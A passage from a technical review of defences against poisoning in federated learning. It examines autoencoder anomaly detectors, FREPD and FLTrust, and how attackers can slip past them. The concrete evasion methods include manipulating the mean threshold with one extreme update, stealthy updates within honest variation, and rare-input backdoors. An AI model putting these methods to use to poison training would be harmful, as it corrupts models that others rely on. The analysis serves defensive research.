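The threshold exceeds the average honest error by *p*(*m* − *h*), and only this margin protects honest clients from removal. In the example with 30 attackers, the margin is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. With a single attacker whose error is 10, it is only 0.09. If the honest errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the server then removes the attacker and about a third of the honest clients. The detector makes fewer false alarms when more clients are malicious, so experiments with 20 to 50 attackers among 100 clients test it under favorable conditions.

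Attackers can also raise the threshold, which is the mean error. Suppose 70 honest clients have an error of 1, 29 attackers have an error of 5, and one more attacker has an error of 1,000. The mean is (70 + 145 + 1,000)/100 = 12.15, so the server removes only the attacker with the error of 1,000 and accepts the other 29. If all 30 attackers had an error of 5, the mean would be 2.2 and the server would remove them all.

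This trick is easy to carry out. Any error above 285 would have protected the other attackers, and a client can produce a huge error by multiplying its update by a large number. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the honest updates, but must control several clients, as in a Sybil attack.

The server could apply the threshold again to the remaining clients. After it removes the extreme attacker, the mean falls to 2.17 and the other 29 attackers exceed it. But the server would need a rule for when to stop, because in a round without attackers, each repetition would remove about half of the remaining honest clients, leaving roughly 50, then 25, then 12.

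Attackers could also lower the mean. Suppose 30 attackers send harmful updates that the autoencoder rebuilds with an error of only 0.2, while the 70 honest clients have errors around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean falls to 0.76, and the server removes the roughly 62 honest clients above it, leaving attackers as almost four-fifths of the remaining clients. This is harder than sending a huge update because the updates must be both harmful and close to the reference. However, attackers could train on the same public dataset to learn what the reference looks like.

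| Errors in the round | Mean | Clients removed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 honest at 1, 30 malicious at 10 | 3.7 | All 30 malicious |
| 100 honest, spread symmetrically around 1 | 1 | About 50 honest |
| 70 honest at 1, 29 malicious at 5, one malicious at 1,000 | 12.15 | One malicious |
| 70 honest spread around 1, 30 malicious at 0.2 | 0.76 | About 62 honest |

### False alarms and their cost

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the false alarms in tests with ten clients. They followed the 2020 configuration and took the reference updates from the test splits of their five datasets. They saved the weights after each pass over the data, so their detector probably had fewer reference updates than one that saves the weights at every step. In the 30 runs without an attacker, the detector flagged three to six of the ten clients, and four on average. This average is slightly below half, as one would expect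 if a few honest clients have unusually large errors that raise the mean error.

The difference between rounds with and without attackers was especially large on MNIST. In 23 of the 24 runs with attackers, the detector caught every malicious client and flagged no honest one. Without attackers, it flagged three or four honest clients out of ten. On CIFAR-10 with one attacker, it caught the attacker every time but also flagged one to three honest clients, as the small margin for a lone attacker would suggest.

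Li and colleagues nevertheless report that the detector causes negligible loss of performance when all clients are honest. Both findings can be true. If honest clients fall above the mean at random, the server averages a random half of them. The random error of that average is about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all the clients, and training over many rounds can usually tolerate this increase.

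A further test by Zhang and colleagues, in which 20 clients trained a model to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, gives some support for this. With the 2020 detector, the global model's accuracy was on average less than one percentage point lower than with their own detector, which had raised hardly any false alarms in the ten-client runs. However, all of these runs included attackers, so they do not directly measure the loss of accuracy in rounds without attackers.

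Some clients may lose more accuracy than the overall figure suggests, because the clients with above-mean errors may not be a random sample. Suppose 90 honest clients have ordinary data and an error of 1, while ten have rare data and an error of 2. The mean is 1.1, so the server removes all ten whenever this pattern recurs, and the model learns nothing from them. If their data make up only a small part of the test set, overall accuracy will barely fall. Detecting this problem requires measuring accuracy separately for the excluded clients or for the classes that only they hold.

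The detector's success at catching attackers also varied between datasets. When four of the ten clients planted a backdoor over several rounds, the backdoor worked less than 0.3% of the time on MNIST and on images of clothing. It worked 56.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, and an average of 85.8% of the time on AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

The AG-News result is the most troubling. In nine of the 12 runs with IID data and attackers, the detector caught no attackers, and across all the IID runs it flagged an average of 63% of the honest clients. The malicious updates in those nine runs all had errors no higher than the mean, as in the last row of the table. The reference updates came from the test split of the same dataset, so using matching data does not alone guarantee that the detector works.

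Zhang and colleagues suspect that the detector represents updates poorly when models are complex, but the AG-News model had only two layers. Part of the explanation may be that the attackers' trigger was a single word, "Hoo". Much of the backdoor may lie in the few weights that represent this word, and a random sample of weights would mostly miss them. That could explain why the malicious updates looked normal, but not why the honest ones so often looked worse than the malicious ones.

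Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and ten clients are far fewer than the 100 in the original experiments. The backdoor succeeded 44.4% of the time on average with ten clients and four attackers, but at most 7.1% of the time with 20 clients on Yahoo Answers. This suggests that either the number of clients matters or the results vary a lot between settings. The evidence for false alarms in quiet rounds is stronger, because they appeared on all five datasets and follow from the arithmetic of the mean.

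### A second filter in FREPD

Some later detectors, such as FL-CLEANER, replace the mean threshold. Gu, He and colleagues (2021) called this threshold naive in *FREPD* but kept it and added a second filter. They were mainly concerned about malicious updates that fall below the mean, since even one might damage the global model.

The second filter requires an estimate of how large reconstruction errors usually are for honest updates. FREPD assumes that no client is malicious during the first five rounds, on the grounds that attackers need time to compromise devices. It trains its variational autoencoder on the clients' updates from those rounds, which makes it closer to the 2019 detector than to the 2020 one. The server then fits eight kinds of probability distribution, including the normal, log-normal and gamma, to the reconstruction errors of these updates and chooses between them with the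 Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between the share of observed errors below any given value and the share that the distribution predicts.

From the sixth round on, the server first removes every update whose error is above the mean. For each remaining update, it uses the fitted distribution to estimate how probable such an error would be for an honest client, and it keeps only those with high probabilities. This should defeat the trick with the extreme attacker. An error of 5 is below a mean of 12.15, but it is very unlikely for an honest client if honest errors cluster tightly around 1.

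However, the second filter cannot reduce false alarms, because it never restores updates that the mean threshold has discarded. In a round without attackers, FREPD's first step still removes about half of the honest clients. Using the fitted distribution alone might work better. A cut-off at its 99th percentile would remove about 1% of honest clients, regardless of the number of attackers, provided that the distribution of honest errors stayed the same throughout training. Five early rounds are little evidence that it would, since the weights change most at the beginning.

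Gu and colleagues do not make clear how many updates the second filter removes. They write that it accepts an update if its probability is higher than that of 90% of all the updates. Taken literally, this rule keeps only one update in ten, or five of the 50 the server received per round in their image experiments. They may have meant a cut-off that keeps 90% of honest updates, which would discard far fewer of them.

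The experiments tested FREPD on vehicle sensor readings, on MNIST with two digits per client, and on ten lower-case letters from FEMNIST, with 10% or 30% of the selected clients malicious. FREPD gave the best accuracy under most of the untargeted attacks, but on FEMNIST the geometric median did better against additive noise and against clients that set all their weights to the same value. Both of these attacks were extreme, since the noise had a standard deviation of 20 and the constant value was 100, whereas the weights of a trained network are usually well below 1.

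The backdoor test on MNIST was more demanding. With one attacker, the 2020 detector did almost as well as FREPD. With 30% of the clients malicious, it let some poisoned updates through and the model learned the backdoor, while FREPD kept the backdoor's success lowest. The second filter may explain this difference, but FREPD also combined the surviving updates with the geometric median, whereas the 2020 detector used plain averaging. The geometric median alone also failed to stop this backdoor, so it cannot explain the whole difference, but it could have limited the effect of any poisoned updates that FREPD missed. A fair test of the filter would combine the surviving updates the same way for both detectors.

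## Whether a harmful update must look abnormal

A detector that scores reconstruction error can protect the global model only if harmful updates look different from honest ones. Li and colleagues argue that they must:

1. FedAvg averages the updates, so small changes by malicious clients have a negligible effect on the global model.
2. An attacker who wants to do damage must therefore make large changes.
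3. An autoencoder trained on normal updates rebuilds a heavily altered update poorly, so its reconstruction error is high.
4. The attacker is therefore either harmless or caught.

This works only if the smallest change that does damage is larger than the ordinary differences between honest clients. As evidence, Li and colleagues plot the embeddings of updates in two dimensions. Honest clients' updates lie close to the centrally produced ones, and malicious updates lie further away. But the plots cover only additive noise on MNIST and sign-flipping on FEMNIST, and neither attack is designed to look normal. Their claim that small changes are harmless relies on averaging and on a theorem about linear regression.

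### The theorem for linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, ⟨*w*, *x*⟩, and its loss is half the squared error. In the theorem, malicious clients train as instructed and then add a vector *ψ*, which Li and colleagues call noise, to their updates. Theorem 1 compares client *k*'s expected weights after its next training step with the attack (*ŵ*) and without it (*w*):

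$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{w}_k^{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}[w_k^{t+1}] = f_a\left(\mathbb{E}[\psi] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta \sum_{i=1}^{B} \langle \psi, x_{k,i}\rangle\, x_{k,i}\Big]\right)$$

Here *f*<sub>a</sub> is the malicious clients' share of the total weight in the average, *η* is the learning rate, *B* is the number of examples in the client's batch, and *x*<sub>k,i</sub> is the *i*-th example.

Li and colleagues omit the proof, but it is short if all malicious clients add the same *ψ*. Averaging shifts the global model by *f*<sub>a</sub>*ψ*, which is the first term. Client *k* then trains from the shifted model. Its prediction for an example *x* is off by *f*<sub>a</sub>⟨*ψ*, *x*⟩, so its training step corrects the model by *η* times that error times *x*. The second term adds up these corrections. With a single weight, inputs of 1, *η* = 0.01, ten examples, *f*<sub>a</sub> = 0.3 and *ψ* = 1, the attack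 shifts the weight by 0.3 and honest training reverses a tenth of that, leaving a shift of 0.27.

Li and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the malicious share and on *ψ*, and that a small *ψ* cannot move the weights far. This is correct for the average shift in a single round of linear regression, but the average shift is a poor measure of damage.

If *ψ* is random noise with a mean of zero, independent of the data, then E[*ψ*] and the expected correction are both zero. The theorem therefore gives an expected shift of zero whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 or 1,000. Yet in Li and colleagues' own simulation, additive noise lowers the model's accuracy, and the loss grows as the share of malicious clients rises.

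The theorem does not cover the variance of the shift. If the model has the best weights, any shift *δ* raises the expected loss by half the average of ⟨*δ*, *x*⟩². This is never negative, so the effects of opposite shifts on the loss do not cancel. Suppose the model has 1,000 weights and independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and 30 of 100 clients each add independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to every weight. After averaging, the noise in each weight has a variance of 30/100² = 0.003. Over 1,000 weights, this adds an error with a variance of 3 to every prediction and raises the expected loss by 1.5, although the expected shift is zero.

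Sign-flipping differs from noise because *ψ* is minus twice the honest update, so its mean is generally not zero. In the simulation, sign-flipping did more damage than noise with the same share of malicious clients. But the theorem has no term for reconstruction error, so it cannot show that a detector would catch the attacker, even where it describes the damage well.

### How small changes add up

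Averaging dilutes a change made by one client much more than a change shared by many. Suppose honest values for some weight have a standard deviation of *σ*, and 20 of 100 clients shift that weight by *σ* in the same direction. None of the 20 values looks odd, since about a third of normally distributed honest values lie at least that far from the mean. The differences among the 80 honest clients largely cancel, so their average has a typical error of *σ*/√80, or about 0.11*σ*. The shared shift does not cancel, so it moves the overall average by 0.2*σ*.

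Shifts also accumulate over rounds. Honest training counteracts them, as in the theorem's second term, but it may do so slowly. If it removes 1% of the shift each round while the attackers keep adding *f*<sub>a</sub>*ψ*, the shift grows until the two balance, at 100*f*<sub>a</sub>*ψ*. With *f*<sub>a</sub> = 0.2 and *ψ* = 0.01, one round moves the weight by 0.002, but the total approaches 0.2, which is 20 times the change that any client adds in one round. This requires the attackers to keep pushing in the same direction. *PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that earlier attacks have limited effect because they coordinate clients within a round but not across rounds.

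A change can also be small in every coordinate but large as a whole. Adding 0.1 to each of 1,000,000 weights gives a change with norm √(1,000,000 × 0.01) = 100. If a unit computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs that all equal 1, raising each of its weights by 0.1 raises the sum by 100.

Whether a detector notices such a change depends partly on how much of the update it examines. Suppose the reconstruction errors of honest updates are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. Over the full vector, the change adds 10,000 to a squared error that is normally 1,000,000, give or take 1,414, so it stands out. In a surrogate vector of 3,000 randomly sampled coordinates, it adds only 30 to a squared error of 3,000, give or take 77, which is too little to distinguish it from normal variation. Random sampling is therefore enough to detect a change spread across the whole update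 only if the change is large in each coordinate.

Even a test on the full vector can miss a malicious update that lacks the variation honest updates have. An update equal to the honest average plus 0.1 in each coordinate is at a distance of 100 from that average, while the honest updates in this example are at about 1,000. A test that flags only large distances would therefore rate the malicious update as the most normal in the round.

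### Attacks within honest variation

In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg challenged the assumption, then common to attacks and defences, that attackers must make large changes to do damage. They trained image classifiers on 51 machines with identically distributed data. The malicious machines, usually 12 of the 51, estimated the mean and spread of each weight from their own data alone and kept their changes within 1.5 standard deviations.

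In a test of how much change a model can tolerate, shifting every weight on every machine by half a standard deviation cut accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. In a second test, on CIFAR-10, about 20% of the machines were malicious and used a shift of one standard deviation. The model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 45% under a trimmed mean and 52% under Bulyan, which combines the two, compared with 28% under plain averaging.

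Li and colleagues are right that averaging dilutes small changes, and averaging did better here than every robust rule. On MNIST, with 24% of the machines malicious, the average moved by only 0.36 standard deviations and the model lost little accuracy. But a 28% loss is still harmful, and the 2020 detector also averages the updates it accepts. The detector may even reduce the dilution by removing honest updates. If its mean threshold removes half of the 80 honest clients but none of the 20 malicious ones, the malicious share rises from 20% to 33%.

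Baruch and colleagues also used small changes to plant a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image. Under the three robust rules, the backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time on MNIST and 80.7% on CIFAR-10. Under averaging, it worked 36.9% of the time on MNIST and 7.3% on CIFAR-10, although larger changes raised the MNIST figure to 100%.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, looked for the most damaging update that is still about as close to the honest updates as those are to one another. When 20% of clients were malicious and knew neither the server's aggregation rule nor the honest clients' updates, the better of the paper's two attacks cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by 31.7 percentage points under MultiKrum, 38.7 under a trimmed mean and 41.1 under Bulyan. On FEMNIST, accuracy under MultiKrum fell from 86.6% to about 7%. On MNIST and a set of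 shopping records, all the attacks did more damage when the data was divided more unevenly among clients.

The same work by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr contains some of the best evidence for the argument that a malicious update will be either harmless or caught. It introduced divide-and-conquer filtering, which similarly assumes that an update can do serious harm only if it deviates strongly from honest updates in some direction. On identically distributed data, none of the attacks they tried against this filter, including one designed specifically to defeat it, reduced the model's accuracy by more than 6.3 percentage points.

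The result weakens when clients' data differ. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences, none of them an autoencoder, against 15 attacks. With divide-and-conquer filtering and one training step per round, accuracy on MNIST averaged 95.1% across the untargeted attacks when the data were IID, but 66.1% when they were not.

Some harmful updates have nothing abnormal for a detector to find. As Tripathi and colleagues explain, label-flipping does damage through an update's direction, which can lie entirely within the benign subspace. An attacker can even copy an honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. A server could look for duplicates, but no test that scores one update at a time can tell the copy from the original. In the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, copying gave up most of the damage an attacker could do, but accuracy, averaged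 over the defences, still fell from 95.1% to 93.7% on MNIST and from 71.2% to 65.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors in rare inputs

The claim that damage takes large changes is weakest for backdoors, as Theorem 1 shows. Suppose one input of the linear model records whether a message contains a rare word that appears in no honest client's data. That input is 0 in every honest example, so if *ψ* changes only its weight, ⟨*ψ*, *x*⟩ is 0 for all of them. The correction term then vanishes, and honest training never reverses the change. If one client in 100 adds 0.2 to the weight in every round, the weight grows by 0.002 a round and reaches 1 after 500 rounds, while accuracy on honest data stays the same.

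Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, showed that neural networks have the same weakness. The attackers chose inputs that are easy to classify but rare or absent in honest clients' data. For example, an image classifier labeled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a digit classifier labeled sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. Across five tasks, including sentiment analysis and next-word prediction, the backdoors worked when only 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious.

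The attacks were tested against five defences: norm clipping (which shrinks oversized updates), Krum, MultiKrum, the geometric median, and adding a little noise to the global model. Attackers who could change only their training data failed against Krum and MultiKrum on the aeroplane task, but got past clipping and the geometric median. Attackers who also limited the size of their updates got past all five defences. Krum sometimes strengthened the backdoor by selecting the malicious update and discarding the honest ones.

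Wang and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can require very little change to the weights. Suppose that altering each chosen input by at most *ε* is enough to make the model misclassify it. Under certain conditions, changing the weights *W* of one layer to some *W*′ then has the same effect on the original inputs and leaves the other outputs alone, with

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

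Here *m* is the number of chosen inputs, and *ρ* is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's activations, which is larger when the inputs produce clearly distinct activations. With *ε* = 0.1, 25 inputs and *ρ* = 5, a change of norm 0.1 is enough. But the theorem requires the activations to be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many units as there are inputs, including the ordinary ones that must stay correct. Few real networks have that many units, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

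Making a detector more sensitive does not solve the problem, because honest clients with rare data send updates that look similar to the attacker's. When Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes to ten honest clients, Krum never selected any of those clients. Excluding them also helps the attacker, because the backdoor weakened when honest clients trained on the same kind of photograph with the right label.

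In the 2025 benchmark, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that rare-input backdoors worked 59.7% of the time on MNIST and 40.5% on CIFAR-10, averaged over all the defences. Simpler backdoors, which add a visible trigger to ordinary images, worked 73.3% and 74.2% of the time, so attackers often do not need the rare-input attack, though it remains a threat.

### Attackers who know the defence

Li and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker could not simply adjust its updates to avoid detection. The first is that the server computes the threshold only after all the updates have arrived, so no client knows it in advance. The second is their assumption that attackers can inspect only an old version of the global model.

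The hidden threshold is weak protection because an attacker does not need to know its exact value. The threshold is the mean error, so if the malicious updates all have the same error, they pass in any round where that error is lower than the honest updates' average. This can happen even when the attacker does not try to evade the detector, as in many of the AG-News runs.

An attacker can also use feedback from the aggregation process to adjust the balance between harm and camouflage in its updates, as the attack in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) does. On two datasets and against nine robust aggregation defences, this raised the attack's success rate by an average of 47.07%.

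The assumption that an attacker has an old model fits a client waiting to be selected, but not one that has just received the current model for training. The attacker still lacks the other clients' updates for that round, but this may make little difference. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests on CIFAR-10 with MultiKrum, attackers who knew both the honest updates and the server's rule cut accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, compared with 31.7 for attackers who knew neither. The gap was larger with Krum, at 43.6 points compared with 30.2. With non-IID data, an attacker's own clients may also be unrepresentative of the others.

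Keeping the autoencoder's weights and the choice of sampled coordinates secret would help the server more than hiding the threshold, because an attacker would find it harder to predict a reconstruction error exactly. The attacker could still stay close to honest updates in general, as attacks that ignore the server's rule do. *XFED* (2026) distinguishes these attacks from those tailored to a particular rule and notes that carefully designed updates of both kinds have got past robust aggregation.

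Attacks tailored to a detector can defeat it completely. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) designed an attack against FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients that deviate. In 13 of 16 settings with FedAvg, the detector missed every malicious client. These figures don't show how much harm the undetected updates did. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) also measured damage, in systems whose clients add noise to protect their privacy. Attacks designed around the defence avoided detection and still destabilised training or significantly lowered accuracy.

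The more convincing defence of the argument is that stealth limits the damage an attack can do. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that plain Gaussian noise reduced accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, averaged over the defences, while the attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced it only to 70.1%. They attribute the smaller drop to a setting that made the attack's changes too small for this dataset, and warn more generally that adding too many constraints to evade detection can weaken an attack.

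Very large deployments also favour the defender. Khan and colleagues simulated a system with about 300,000 clients, using posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. When fewer than 5% of clients were malicious, an untargeted attack had no effect, even on plain averaging. The 20% share usually used in experiments did damage, but an attacker would need to control 60,000 devices to reach it. This result does not extend to backdoors, which Wang and colleagues planted with 1% of clients or fewer.

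Attackers sacrifice less damage by being stealthy when honest clients differ more from one another. On IID MNIST data with one training step per round, one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's stealthy attacks reduced average accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the 2025 benchmark, while sign-flipping reduced it by 45. On non-IID data, the stealthy attack reduced accuracy by 66 points and sign-flipping by 51. Data in federated learning are usually non-IID, so an attacker may do more damage by looking normal.

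Li and colleagues did not test attackers who try to get past the autoencoder. Even their backdoor attackers altered their updates only to survive averaging. The 2020 detector's high F1 scores therefore show that it catches attackers who do not try to hide. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 defence papers and found that about 40% relied on simple attacks such as sign-flipping and random noise. To test the argument that an update is either harmless or caught, researchers would need to simulate attackers who know the autoencoder and aim for low reconstruction errors, then measure the damage done by the updates it accepts.

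## What makes a reference update clean and unbiased

A detector that compares client updates with reference updates can be no better than the reference updates. Papers on such defences usually require only that the reference data be "clean". *H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines clean data as uncorrupted and trustworthy, but does not specify how closely the data must resemble the clients' own. The server may even take its reference from a single client known to be honest. If that client holds only threes and eights, the reference is clean but a poor guide to what a client with sevens should send.

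### Five separate requirements

Good reference data are free of poisoning, follow the clients' overall distribution, have correct labels and are numerous enough. The server must also train on them at the same stage and in the same way as the clients. For a model that reads digits, each requirement can fail while the other four hold:

| Requirement | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|
| No poisoning | An insider adds a small mark to some images of fives. The labels are right and the mix of digits is unchanged, but the model learns to read the mark as a five. |
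| Clients' distribution | The server has thousands of correctly labelled images, nearly all of them ones. |
| Correct labels | Hired workers honestly mistake some handwritten sevens for ones. |
| Enough examples | The server draws ten images at random from the right distribution. Each digit has a 35% chance of being absent. |
| Stage and style of training | The server has ideal data but takes one training step where clients take ten, or compares clients' updates in round 500 with its own from round 1. |

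A larger dataset does not correct a wrong distribution. In *Bant* (2025), the server scores clients using a sample of its own data. A larger sample brings the measured loss closer to the loss on all of the server's data, but this helps only if those data resemble the clients'.

The last requirement is the easiest to meet, because the server controls its own training. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the server starts each round from the current global model and trains on 1,000 retained clean images, 100 per class, with the clients' own optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of passes. *OptiGradTrust* (2025) refreshes its variational autoencoder every 20 rounds. Li and colleagues (2020) train their detector's autoencoder once, before federated training starts.

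### When an update is unbiased

Let *F*<sub>k</sub>(*w*) be the average loss on client *k*'s data when the model has weights *w*. The loss on all the clients' pooled data is then

$$F(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

Suppose a participant starts from *w* and takes one training step with learning rate *η*. Its update *u* is unbiased if

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid w] = -\eta \nabla F(w)$$

For several steps, the right-hand side becomes the expected result of the same number of steps on the pooled data.

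Central training on the pool meets this condition because a random batch is equally likely to include any example, so the average gradient over all possible batches is the gradient of *F*. A client's batches are just as random, but they come only from its own data. Its expected update is −*η*∇*F*<sub>k</sub>(*w*), which differs from the unbiased one by

$$b_k = -\eta\big(\nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F(w)\big)$$

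A digit-reading network adds a constant to its score for each digit. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative for this constant is the probability the model gives the digit minus the digit's share of the data. An untrained model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. On a pool with equal numbers of each digit, the derivative is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so on average the constants don't change. For a client with only threes and eights, in equal numbers, it is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for those two digits and 0.1 for the other eight. With learning rate *η*, the first training step therefore raises the constants for three and eight by 0.4*η* and lowers the rest by 0.1*η*. Adding more threes and eights in equal numbers would not change these amounts.

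The average of all clients' updates, weighted by the amount of data, is unbiased if each client takes a single step, because the clients' biases add up to zero. With several steps, the biases no longer cancel exactly. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data have losses ½*w*² and 2(*w* − 1)², and both start at *w* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, their average is 0.2, the same as if they had trained on the pooled data. After two steps, it is 0.32, while pooled training gives 0.35. If they train until they stop improving, they end at 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5, although the best weight for the pooled data is 0.8.

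The word "unbiased" also has a weaker meaning in this literature. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, assume that each client's gradient is unbiased for that client's own loss, and separately limit how far the gradient of that loss can be from the global one. A client with only threes and eights satisfies the first condition no matter how large its *b*<sub>k</sub> is. Li and colleagues use the stronger sense when they call centrally produced updates unbiased. But central training on a public dataset is unbiased only for that dataset, unless the dataset's distribution matches that of the clients' data, as it roughly did when Li and colleagues used a benchmark's test split.

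An unbiased reference can still be inaccurate. A small random sample from the clients' pool gives the right update on average across all possible samples, but the server draws only one. If that sample happens to contain few sevens, the reference update has the same error in every round.

### How large the honest bias may be

Li and colleagues accept that honest clients' updates are biased. They assume this bias is small compared with the distance between a malicious update and an unbiased one, and support the assumption with two-dimensional plots in which the malicious embeddings lie apart from the honest ones.

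The plots do not show how large the gap was, because Li and colleagues do not explain how they reduced the embeddings from 100 dimensions to two, and some common methods keep neighbours together without preserving distances. On FEMNIST, the flipped updates appear as a mirror image of the honest ones, but the detector relies on reconstruction error, which could be equal for two mirror-image groups. The F1 score of 0.97 for that attack is better evidence that the errors differed. Neither plot includes a backdoor, although the detector's lowest score was for a backdoor on FEMNIST.

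The bias in honest updates may not always be small. Khan and colleagues found that clients' updates lie further apart on FEMNIST than on MNIST, and that FLDetector missed every attacker on FEMNIST. They also found that the trimmed mean was robust only on MNIST, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a defense will work on harder datasets.

The assumption can hold for an unbiased reference but fail for a shifted one. Suppose honest updates lie 1 unit from the unbiased reference and a malicious update lies 3 units from it. If the wrong kind of public data shifts the reference by 5 units, at right angles to the malicious deviation, the malicious update is √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 units from the new reference. An honest update biased towards the new reference is 4 units away, but one biased in the opposite direction is 6 units away, further than the malicious update. If the reference instead shifts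 3 units towards the malicious update, the two coincide.

### Scoring clients by direction in FLTrust

The most useful measurements of what a poor reference does come from a defence that is not spectral. In Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server holds a root dataset and trains on it in every round, starting from the current global model and using the clients' own procedure. This gives a reference update *g*<sub>0</sub>. All updates here are differences from the global model. Client *i*'s trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update *g*<sub>i</sub> and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

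$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages the results, weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}, \qquad \bar g_i = \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i$$

Suppose the reference is (1, 0), an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6) and a malicious one sends (10, −100). Their trust scores are 0.8 and about 0.1. Rescaling shrinks the malicious update to length 1, and the weighted average is about (0.72, 0.42), whereas plain averaging would give (5.4, −49.7). A sign-flipped copy of the honest update would have a cosine of −0.8, so it would get no weight.

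FLTrust's root dataset has 100 examples by default. Cao and colleagues drew them at random from the clients' training pool and removed them from it, so the root dataset had the same distribution as the pool. In most experiments, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. In one test, MNIST-0.5, they divided the clients into ten groups, one per digit, and assigned each image to its digit's group with probability 0.5 and otherwise to one of the other groups. FLTrust's error rate in this test was 0.05 without an attack and at most 0.06 under any attack they tried, including an adaptive attack that optimises the malicious updates against FLTrust's own rule with full knowledge of the system.

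The server uses its reference update to guide the average of the clients' updates, but leaves it out of the average itself. When the server included its own update with a trust score of 1, the error rate under the adaptive attack rose from 0.06 to 0.94. A model trained only on the 100 root images had an error rate of 0.21, so those images were far from enough to replace the clients' data.

### Root datasets tilted towards one class

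Cao and colleagues then made the root dataset less representative by drawing a growing share of it from class 1 and the rest evenly from the other classes. They call class 1's share the bias probability. With ten classes, a share of 0.1 is representative. The table gives error rates, where 0.90 is no better than guessing.

| Share from class 1 | MNIST-0.5, no attack | MNIST-0.5, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
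|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

FLTrust tolerates moderate bias in the reference data but fails abruptly when the bias grows. On MNIST-0.5, the error under the adaptive attack roughly doubles as class 1's share of the reference data rises to 0.6, and at 0.8 the model is useless. On CIFAR-10, the error without any attack jumps from 0.21 to 0.90 as the share rises from 0.6 to 0.8. No client is malicious in that case, so the biased reference causes the failure, probably because FLTrust gives most weight to updates that favour class 1 and little or none to the others.

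The point of failure varies between datasets and attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the adaptive attack succeeded completely at 0.6. An attack originally designed for Krum also succeeded completely at 0.6 when MNIST images were spread evenly among the clients, but FLTrust withstood the same attack at 0.6 on the less even MNIST-0.5 split, with an error of 0.12. Evenly spread data should be easier to defend, so the exact thresholds deserve little confidence.

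The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of bias from the effect of having few images of some digits. With 100 root images and a share of 0.8, only 20 images remain for the other nine digits, or about two each. A dataset of 10,000 images with the same share would have about 220 of each, and might work better. Cao and colleagues found that 100 images were enough, but they varied the size, from 50 to 500, only for representative datasets.

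*martFL* (2023) confirms the dependence in a marketplace where a buyer pays for clients' contributions to a model. There, FLTrust matched the accuracy of a rival method, CFFL, only when FLTrust's root dataset was unbiased.

### Why the theorem does not explain 100 examples

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between FLTrust's model and the best model *w*\* that holds for any number of malicious clients. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and one local step per round. It also assumes that the root dataset and every client's data are independent samples from one distribution, so the bound does not cover the experiments with non-IID clients or biased root datasets.

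After many rounds, the bound on the distance is 12*α*Δ<sub>1</sub>/*ρ*, where *α* is the learning rate, *ρ* describes the speed of convergence, and

$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1 \sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\,\sqrt{d \ln 6 + \ln\frac{3}{\delta}}$$

Here |*D*<sub>0</sub>| is the number of root examples, *d* the number of model weights, *σ*<sub>1</sub> the noise in the gradient along any single direction, and *δ* the probability that the bound fails. Apart from the small last term, Δ<sub>1</sub> grows as √(*d*/|*D*<sub>0</sub>|).

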